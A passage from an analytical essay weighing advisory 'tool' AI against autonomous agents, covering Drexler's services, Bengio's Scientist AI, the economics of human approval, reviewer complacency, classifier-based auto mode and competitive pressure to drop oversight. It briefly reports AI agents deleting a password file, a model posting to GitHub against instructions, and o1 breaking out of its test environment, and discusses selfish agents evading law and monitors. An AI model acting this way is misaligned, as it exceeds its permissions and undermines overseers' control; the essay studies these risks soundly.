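This is mathematically correct, because adding options to a list can't lower the highest value on it. But a real system picks the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose advice is always worth 10, while acting is worth 12 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth. An agent that recognises every bad case, and only gives advice there, averages 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.8. If it recognises only half of them, it averages 8.8, which is worse than the tool's 10. It has to recognise more than 70% of the bad cases to do better than the tool. The coding agents that deleted the only copy of a password file could have asked first, which would have been better.

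Gwern states part of this assumption himself. He writes that the proof holds if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for exploring to be worthwhile. He also accepts that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. His claim is about long-run performance, so a developer with a fixed budget might still get better results from a tool.

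Even for a trained system, the drawbacks of extra options can outweigh the benefits. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) discusses a "tool-use tax" that arises because each tool an agent can use takes up space in its prompt. Adding a tool therefore helps only if it improves the work enough to make up for this. On a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, limiting OpenAI's Codex to a single tool that runs code cut costs by about 20% compared with the cheapest alternative. The restricted system was still an agent, so this result doesn't show that advisers are better, only that fewer options saved money in this case.

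The proof also assumes that an unused option has no drawbacks. An agent that could make payments but never does still holds the bank password, and a thief might steal the password or persuade the agent to use it. The owner has to pay for monitoring and perhaps insurance. Customers may prefer an adviser that cannot touch their money. Any comparison of safety should include these drawbacks, but V leaves them out if it measures only how well the machine does its task.

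Finally, a tool normally works with a person who can act on its advice, so an agent should be compared with a person using a tool. Gwern expects people to contribute less as machines improve, until people introduce more errors than they correct. That may happen in some jobs, but the prediction does not follow from the inequality. The proof shows only that an ideal agent, which judges all its options correctly and gives up nothing to have them, will never do worse than a tool.

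### Choosing what to learn

Gwern's better argument is that choosing makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a program must find the temperature at which a chemical starts to break down, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. It would need roughly a thousand experiments at random temperatures, but only ten if it could choose each temperature to halve the remaining range. Gwern finds the same advantage throughout AI, in systems that choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, or how to design another network.

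His most striking example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could try positions that never came up in human games. A system that learns only from a fixed record of human behaviour may learn very little about situations that people avoid.

This is good evidence that choice helps learning, but "action" here has a broad meaning. It includes a program selecting its own training photographs, which gives it no power over anything outside the laboratory. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, it displayed each move on a screen and a DeepMind researcher placed the stone, so it worked as an adviser even though it had trained as an agent. The case for choice in learning therefore doesn't show that a machine needs permission to act once people start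 using it.

Training by results can still affect the advice, and through it what people do. Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent", because Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps whatever increases traffic and advertising revenue. YouTube's recommendation system is clearer evidence. It only displays videos, so its output looks like a tool's by Karnofsky's definition, but YouTube began training it on the later effects of its suggestions. A researcher who led the work said in 2019 that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

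Honest advice can also do harm when everyone takes it. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel to the same town by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, everyone takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Now a shortcut opens that takes no time and joins the two narrow roads. A route planner correctly recommends the narrow roads to each driver as quicker, all 4,000 use both, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone. This is Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it.

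### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in detail that people can have very capable AI without building one general agent. He described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job with limited resources and then delivering its result. To help people plan a factory, for example, one service could propose designs, another look for safety problems and a third estimate costs, and people would choose between the results. Bostrom had objected that an economy contains too many changing tasks for anyone to write special software for each. Drexler answered that developing new services could itself be a service.

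He also had an answer to manipulative advice. Developers can score advice by what would happen if people followed it, without crediting the adviser for persuading them. The adviser then scores no higher for making a plan sound better than it is. This removes one reason to manipulate people, though a plan could still have a side effect that nobody thought to score.

Drexler did not deny that people would build agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Since then, developers have mostly built general models and adapted them to many jobs, rather than building the array of specialised services he described. But he was right that a general capability need not come with a general task. The same model can write a program for one customer and summarise a contract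 for another, finishing each job separately.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose changing the training itself to produce a "Scientist AI". It would develop theories that explain the data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Its only "actions" would be to calculate probabilities. The researchers argue that removing either a system's goals or its means of acting would be enough to stop it being an agent, but they restrict both as a precaution.

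Suppose an engineer asks whether a software patch will crash a server. One theory, to which the system gives a probability of 70%, implies a 1% chance of a crash. Another, at 30%, implies a 20% chance. The system combines them:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067

The system estimates a 6.7% chance of a crash. If it had used only the theory it rated most probable, it would have estimated 1%, so keeping both theories makes it more cautious.

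*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea into a formal safety argument. Bengio's team wrote it for LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the two main design choices. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their goals or biases. Training rewards it for how well its theories explain the data, never for the effects of its answers. LawZero calls this second property consequence invariance, and both YouTube's system and the program that drives the patient to despair lack it.

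The main result is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers to many separate questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. The argument is mathematical, so it addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that "just make suggestions" was only English. But it covers only training that meets the conditions, and it is not a test of a finished system, which LawZero is still building. In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues also discussed how Scientist AI might acquire the properties of an agent, either by accident or through deliberate modification.

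It might be easy to turn an adviser into an agent deliberately. Someone could reverse Karnofsky's swap by asking an honest predictor how likely each of a thousand plans is to succeed, then writing a short program to carry out the one with the best chance.

The predictor's designers expect it to work with agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies two ways it could be used, to speed up research and to act as a guardrail for any agent, however it was built. In the guardrail that *AI Safety* (2026) describes, an agent proposes an action, such as installing a patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. Someone must decide how much predicted risk to accept. If the guardrail allows anything with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and agents take a million actions a day that fall just under that limit, about 100 will cause serious harm every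 day even if every forecast is accurate. The predictor would remain an adviser, but the system around it would act without a person approving each step.

### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that a machine can't become good at long, difficult tasks without also behaving as though it wants things. A machine wants a result, in his sense, if it keeps bringing that result about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels any desire.

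Persistence makes a system much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each with a 3% chance of an obstacle. A system that gives up at the first obstacle finishes about 5% of the time, but one that gets past nine obstacles in ten finishes about 74% of the time. Developers who select systems that finish long projects will therefore select for persistence.

Soares added that the target need not be the one developers had in mind. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they came to want good food and admiring friends, and later invented contraception. He worries that a machine skilled at overcoming obstacles, and pursuing a goal its makers didn't choose, would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

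This last step does not follow from persistence alone. A satellite navigation device finds a new route after every wrong turn, which is a simple kind of persistence, but it stops as soon as the driver cancels the journey. Soares can reply that the device cannot prevent the cancellation, whereas a general problem-solver might be able to. But if the machine's target is to do what its user currently wants, a cancellation changes the target rather than obstructing it. Much therefore depends on whether training can reliably produce that target. The model that posted to GitHub against its instructions is a reason to doubt that it can, while the coding agents that stop to ask questions show that some persistent systems do defer to their users.

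Other critics doubt that long-term planning brings such a large advantage. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that in a world full of chance events, looking further ahead soon brings diminishing returns. Machines that do short-term tasks for people who set the long-term direction might then compete well with machines that plan for years. People can also keep pursuing the goal themselves, as when a driver tells the machine that a bridge is closed and asks for another route. The machine remains an adviser, but the driver has to ask again whenever a route is blocked.

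*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wishing for them, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* gives a similar account of present methods, arguing that models pick up goals both from the people whose text they imitate and from reinforcement learning. But Bengio thinks another kind of training could avoid this. If he can build a predictor that is as capable as today's agents without being goal-directed, the supplement's claim will need to be narrowed. It may hold for machines that carry out long tasks but not for those that understand such tasks well enough to advise on them.

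### From chatbots to agents

Karnofsky based his expectation on the software of 2012, most of which he thought worked as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out at the time that much of it did not. A computer reassigns its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of showing workers how to move their arms. People notice the software they interact with and overlook software that runs in the background.

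For a short time, the most capable AI fit Karnofsky's picture. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it answered in text and left any action to the user. In March 2023 the company announced plugins that connected it to other services, and within weeks hobbyists were running agents like ChaosGPT. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) contrasts a language model, which can describe a trading strategy, with an agent, which can carry out the trades. It also notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user gives it a suitable tool and the necessary access. Karnofsky was therefore right that people could choose whether to let an AI act, but wrong about which they would come to prefer for many tasks.

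*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who had put agents to work. Of these, 80% cited increased productivity as a benefit and 72% cited fewer hours of human work, but only 12% cited reduced risk. Among those who had compared agents with alternatives, 83% preferred agents. These figures probably overstate the general preference, because the survey is unlikely to include people who tried agents and gave up. The alternatives also included having people do the work, so the survey does not directly compare agents with advisers. Machines are also still used in ways close to advising. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval by default.

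In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the economists O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue that society should reverse the trend and put tool AI before agents. They borrow Ivan Illich's distinction between "convivial" tools, which people control and which increase their independence, and industrial tools, which make people dependent. They consider AI convivial when it helps someone solve a problem, but not when it decides on the person's behalf. They also want non-profit or collectively owned organisations to develop AI, because they think competition and profit now push developers away from safety.

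This is an argument about what people ought to prefer, and it doesn't predict what buyers will choose. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the ordinary rule that buyers automate when they expect total benefits to exceed total costs. Buyers can leave harm to other people and a general loss of independence out of that calculation unless the law makes them pay for these effects.

How much a buyer gives up by choosing an adviser also depends on the work. O'Neill and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has sped up research without taking actions itself. Biologists lose little by keeping it as an adviser, since they would have to do the laboratory work anyway. Someone with 200 unanswered emails loses more, because an assistant that only drafts replies leaves 200 drafts to read and send.

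## Cost and speed as reasons to remove human approval

A person takes about the same time to read and send 200 drafted emails no matter how quickly the assistant writes them. As machines get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time spent on each job, so an owner who began by approving everything has a growing reason to stop. This applies whenever the machine works well enough and the person is slower, even if the company has no competitors and even if Gwern is wrong that agents are more intelligent than tools.

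### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as the other parts allow. If the part that gets faster took a fraction p of the original time, and it becomes s times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Amdahl was writing about computers with several processors, but the formula also fits an approval step. Suppose a machine takes 9 minutes to prepare an insurance claim and a person takes 1 minute to approve it, so p is 0.9. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 10 minutes to 1.9, so the whole job is only about 5.3 times faster.

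| Machine's time | Approval time | Total | Approval's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 0.9 minutes | 1 minute | 1.9 minutes | 53% |
| 0.09 minutes | 1 minute | 1.09 minutes | 92% |

Dropping the approval step would save a tenth of the time in the first row and make the job about 12 times faster in the last. The temptation to drop it grows because the rest of the job takes less time, even though the approval takes no longer than before and the machine may make just as many mistakes.

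The company could instead buy more machines and let them work while the person reviews. One reviewer can keep up with nine of the slow machines but would fall slightly behind a single machine from the second row, which finishes a claim every 0.9 minutes. When machines finish claims faster than the reviewer can check them, claims pile up unless the company hires more reviewers or shortens the one-minute review, for example by having people approve claims in batches or approve a plan instead of every step.

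The example also assumes that the reviewer is at their desk. If an agent asks for permission at six in the evening and its user returns at nine the next morning, a one-minute approval delays the work by 15 hours. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company offers an alternative to approving each action because users who must approve every command can't "kick off a large task and walk away".

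*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where unreviewed work built up between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main code. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

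The company coped mainly by having software review code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

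The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about faults that show up quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about security holes, or about code that will be hard to maintain in three years because nobody read it.

### Too fast to stop

An owner who drops the approval step may still plan to watch the machine and step in when something goes wrong. Wiener doubted in 1960 that this would work with fast machines. By the time a driver has seen the danger and stopped the car, he wrote, it may already have hit a wall. He compared the owner of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can't stand up because the brain gets no signals about the position of the muscles, even though the muscles work. An off switch is likewise useful only if the owner learns in time that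 they should press it.

According to the market regulator, the SEC (2013), the American trading firm Knight Capital had left an unused, defective function in the program that sent its orders to the stock market. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, the program sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. The firm bought and sold over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

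Nobody could have approved these orders one at a time. At one a minute, without sleep, a person would need more than seven years to approve 4 million orders. But the firm had a chance to notice the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and no one acted on them. This failure to act on feedback is close to Wiener's ataxia.

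The SEC criticised the firm, among other things, for having no automatic control that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders coming in. Such a control could have stopped the trading within seconds. At that speed, people can keep control only by setting limits beforehand and having another machine enforce them. The trading program was conventional software with no discretion. If a simple fault can do so much damage before anyone reacts, an agent that makes its own choices needs limits at least as much.

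### When a review pays for itself

Most work is slower than share trading, so people could review it if they thought it worth the money. A review pays for itself when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of a review

Suppose a review costs $2, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $200. A review then saves an average of $120 (0.6 × $200) times the machine's error rate, so it is worth its cost only if the machine makes errors in more than about 1.7% of tasks. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the average saving falls from $6 to $1.20, which is less than the review costs.

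At a 1% error rate, the company needs about 167 reviews to catch one error, so it spends $333 to save $200. A manager will see this in the accounts, and dropping the reviews is a sensible response to a machine that has become reliable.

Suppose each task also carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a $50 million loss, perhaps because the machine could wipe the company's records. This adds $5 to the expected loss per task. If the reviewer catches 60% of these cases too, each review is worth another $3. At the 1% error rate, the total value of a review rises from $1.20 to $4.20, so the company should keep paying for reviews.

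The accounts probably won't show this. A company that handles 1,000 tasks a day would suffer such a loss about once in 27 years, and until then it would save about $290,000 a year by skipping reviews. As the machine becomes more reliable on ordinary tasks, reviewers catch fewer errors and the visible reason for review disappears. Protection against a disaster therefore weakens, because the disaster that would justify review hasn't happened yet and doesn't appear in any record.

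The weakness of this argument is that the one-in-ten-million chance of disaster has to be estimated. If the true chance were one in a hundred million, the risk would add only 30 cents to the expected cost of each task, and the company would be right to stop reviewing. The break-even point is about one in 37 million. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance was below that, the company would need to complete about 112 million tasks without a disaster, which would take 300 years. It has to estimate the chance another way, such as by examining what the machine could destroy.

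It may also be able to reduce the loss. If the machine can't delete the backups, the $50 million loss may become a $50,000 one, and the extra $3 becomes a fraction of a cent. Limits like this are often cheaper than reviewing everything, and they still work when the reviewer is tired.

The rule also leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. At an error rate of 3%, a review saves an average of $3.60 and costs $2, so it would normally be worthwhile. But if the reviewer also rejects 5% of good work, and each wrong rejection costs $40, the average cost of a review rises by $1.94 to $3.94, which is more than it saves.

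### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The 60% figure was an assumption, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as machines improve, which psychologists call automation complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks missed more of its failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

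*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes two more recent experiments. In one, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists did better but were still misled. In the other, recruiters who received help from a better AI read applications less carefully than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect, and made worse choices.

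Reviewers of AI agents may do worse still. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who reviewed an agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

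If the reviewer in the earlier example caught 13.6% of errors instead of 60%, a $2 review would be worth its price only if the error rate were above about 7.4%. Even counting the possible $50 million loss, the review would be worth only 95 cents at an error rate of 1%. The risk of a rare disaster therefore justifies paying for review only if the reviewer checks the work well instead of just clicking "yes".

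Anthropic also tested an automatic check, called a classifier, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89.0%. People refused only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

These results favour a change that Anthropic was making to its own product, so they deserve some suspicion. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Tired people also fail in different ways at different times, whereas someone who finds a way past a classifier may be able to use it against every customer. But research on complacency would predict the decline over a session, and it is hard to see how a company could rely on people who miss most dangerous commands even when they know they are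 being evaluated.

Human review can also make a good machine's results worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is close to an approval step.

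The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. One study in the review used the same design for several tasks, and two of them show the contrast.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't and overrule correct answers. Across all the experiments, adding a person to a better AI lowered performance (g = −0.54), but adding an AI to a better person produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46).

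More recent studies of generative AI have not reversed the main finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

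If these averages carry over to ordinary work, people will add less by approving each answer as machines overtake them at more tasks. This supports removing some approval steps, but it doesn't settle whether to remove them where disasters are possible. The experiments measured average performance, and no experiment of ordinary size could measure how often people prevent a one-in-ten-million loss. A reviewer who makes a few good answers worse but stops the machine from deleting the records may still be worth having.

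### How much autonomy users grant

Experienced users of AI agents are already turning off the approval step more often, but they also interrupt the agent more, Anthropic found in a February 2026 study. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work between a request and the agent's next stop. More experienced users did so in about 9%. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the more experienced users had moved from approver to observer.

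Most unattended work is still short. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand reached the 45 minutes that the study also reports. But on Anthropic's service for outside developers, people had some part in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is least practical when a task has many steps, and mistakes in such tasks may also be the hardest to notice afterwards.

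Anthropic concludes that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is plausible for badly written code, which a user can see and undo, but less so for the password file deleted in the tests by Qu and colleagues, which was already gone by the time the user could interrupt.

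One solution is to ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people reviewed only those at $2 each, the cost would average 1.6 cents across all actions. However, Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and an agent would need to recognise an irreversible action before taking it. Before deleting a file, for example, it would need to know whether a copy exists.

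People seem to pay more attention when asked about fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out individual actions. They were not necessarily being careless, since most of the actions were probably harmless. But they rejected the agent's plans for whole tasks 39% of the time. Users can understand a plan and disagree with it, while repeated requests to run commands look much alike.

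By then, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. They were trying to finish some work without another interruption, and few of them can have thought they were giving a machine independent judgement. As a result, the agent made more decisions without anyone's approval.

Anthropic then changed the default, which had been to ask the user about every action. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which the classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Enterprise customers at first had to choose the mode themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to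 live systems.

In a sample of sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Auto mode may well be safer than a bored user, but it makes a classifier, rather than a person, decide which actions are too dangerous. Software then has to identify the consequential actions, which Feng and colleagues describe as an open problem.

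Programmers are also reviewing less of the finished work, although the pattern varies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. AI-assisted changes from contributors who owned little of a project's code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did.

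That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so AI itself may not be the cause. The rate was much lower, below 30%, for "fleet operators", whose work showed the strongest signs of automation. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of its members were evidently already working with little supervision.

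### How large the gains are

The evidence is mixed on whether removing human approval saves enough money to explain why companies do it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. These averages cover the 564 of the study's 802 developers who were active for at least three months.

Some of that increase would have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain fell to 1.46 times. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and most of the rest of the gain came with months of further use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. In the company's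 older code, the effect was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

Earlier studies of how AI affects productivity found widely varying results. Engineers at Microsoft produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but a public-sector study found no significant change. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although those tools were much weaker than today's.

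At this company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The company was therefore paying more than ten times as much for AI per pull request. Review now accounts for a larger share of the waiting time and, if each review costs the same as before, a smaller share of the total cost. The argument for removing approval in this case is therefore mainly about speed.

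The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The results suggest that few companies have turned faster work into much profit. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

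These are respondents' own estimates, and profits may lag behind investment, as they did when companies first bought computers. The survey also gives little reason to think that removing people makes AI profitable, since the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains were more likely than others to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output. Most respondents still expected to spend more on AI in the coming year, including many whose organisations had yet to profit from it.

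## Competition as a reason to grant autonomy, and what holds it back

Companies have a reason to stop checking and approving their machines' work when the savings in cost and time make that profitable. Competition can lead them to stop even when they would all be better off continuing, because a company that would rather keep checking may stop if it expects a rival to stop first.

### A game with two firms

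Suppose two firms handle insurance claims with equally good machines. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether a person must approve every claim. If both require approval, they share the market and each earns 3. If only one drops the requirement, that firm pays claims faster, attracts customers and earns 4, while the slower firm earns 1. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other, and the mistakes people would have caught reduce each firm's earnings to 2.

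| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| Firm A removes approval | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps approval, A earns 4 by removing it and 3 by keeping it. If B removes approval, A earns 2 by removing it and 1 by keeping it. So A does better by removing approval whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both remove it and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has to be foolish for this to happen, so the claim that no developer would be so stupid doesn't rule it out.

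Now suppose that regulators or courts charge 2 to any firm that removes approval.

| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 2 |
| Firm A removes approval | A earns 2, B earns 1 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

If B keeps approval, A earns 3 by keeping it and 2 by removing it. If B removes approval, A earns 1 by keeping it and 0 by removing it. Each firm now does better by keeping approval whatever its rival does, so both keep it, each earns 3, and neither pays the charge.

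Any charge above 1 would have this effect if the firm were certain to pay it, because removing approval gains a firm exactly 1. If the firm has only a 40% chance of getting caught, a charge of 2 costs it 0.8 on average, and removing approval is still worthwhile. The charge must also apply to both firms. If the regulator has power only over A, A keeps approval and earns 1 while B removes it and earns 4. A would have earned 2 with no rule, so it has good reason to lobby against the rule or move abroad.

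Firms that compete year after year might manage without a charge. Suppose each keeps approval as long as the other does, and removes it permanently once it finds that the other has removed it. Let d be the value a firm puts on next year's earnings compared with this year's. Keeping approval is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, and removing it is worth 4 + 2d + 2d² + …, so keeping it is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more. Most firms value next year's earnings more than that. But if a firm can hide the removal for five years, it earns 4 in each of them, and d has to be at least 0.87. Voluntary restraint therefore depends heavily on how soon rivals can detect a breach.

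All these results assume that a firm gains by removing approval while its rival keeps it. Whether it does is an old dispute.

### From Butler to Hendrycks

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines", which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He proposed that machines evolve as animals do, but are selected for their usefulness to people. Watches, for example, might one day drive clocks to extinction. He thought people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and would eventually become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would probably treat people kindly, because machines would still need people to feed and repair them.

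It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, since he ended by demanding the destruction of every machine. If readers replied that destroying them was impossible, he wrote, they would prove that their servitude had already begun. Whether people could give up their machines is a reasonable test of dependence, even if the rest is a joke. A firm that has dismissed everyone who could approve claims, for example, can't easily go back to having people approve them.

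Butler took the opposite view in the same newspaper two years later. He wrote that it was a mistake to "animalise" machines, which are extra limbs that people add to their bodies. A railway train, for example, is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. This is a version of the instrumental view. But Butler did not abandon his earlier idea. In 1872 he published *Erewhon*, a novel set in a country that has destroyed its modern machines, and he recalled in a preface that the 1863 letter was the first part of it he wrote.

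In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between owners rewards machine traits nobody would choose, as well as usefulness. This answers an obvious objection that Butler left unanswered in his letter, that if the machines most useful to people spread, the result should be a world full of useful machines. Hendrycks expects companies to check an AI's output carefully at first, then remove the checks for efficiency as months pass without a correction. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, and may give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do this fall behind those that don't.

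Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to anything that meets three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Individuals differ in their traits.
2. Later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

AI products meet all three, since developers sell different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever sells. He also cites the Price equation, which gives the change in the average level of a trait, z, from one generation to the next:

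Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here w is each variant's growth rate and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures whether variants with the trait grow faster. The second measures how the trait changes within each variant from one generation to the next.

Suppose people approve half of an industry's work, and machines do the other half without approval. Unapproved work grows by 10% a year and approved work by 5%. If z is 1 for unapproved work and 0 for approved work, the first term is 0.0125 / 1.075, or about 0.012, so the unapproved share rises from 50% to 51.2% in a year and to about 61% after ten years. This can happen without any firm changing its policy or anyone deciding that the industry should work this way.

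The second term represents human intervention. If managers or regulators restored approval to about 2.3% of the unapproved work each year, the approved share would stay at 50%. Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore proves that there is a pressure, but not that it will prevail. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent this, though he thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

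He also claims that the AIs that spread most will tend to be selfish. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes do better for its owner. He defines selfishness by its effects, as behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, and his examples include a parasite that takes over the bodies of ants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand, which an AI could do because its user asked.

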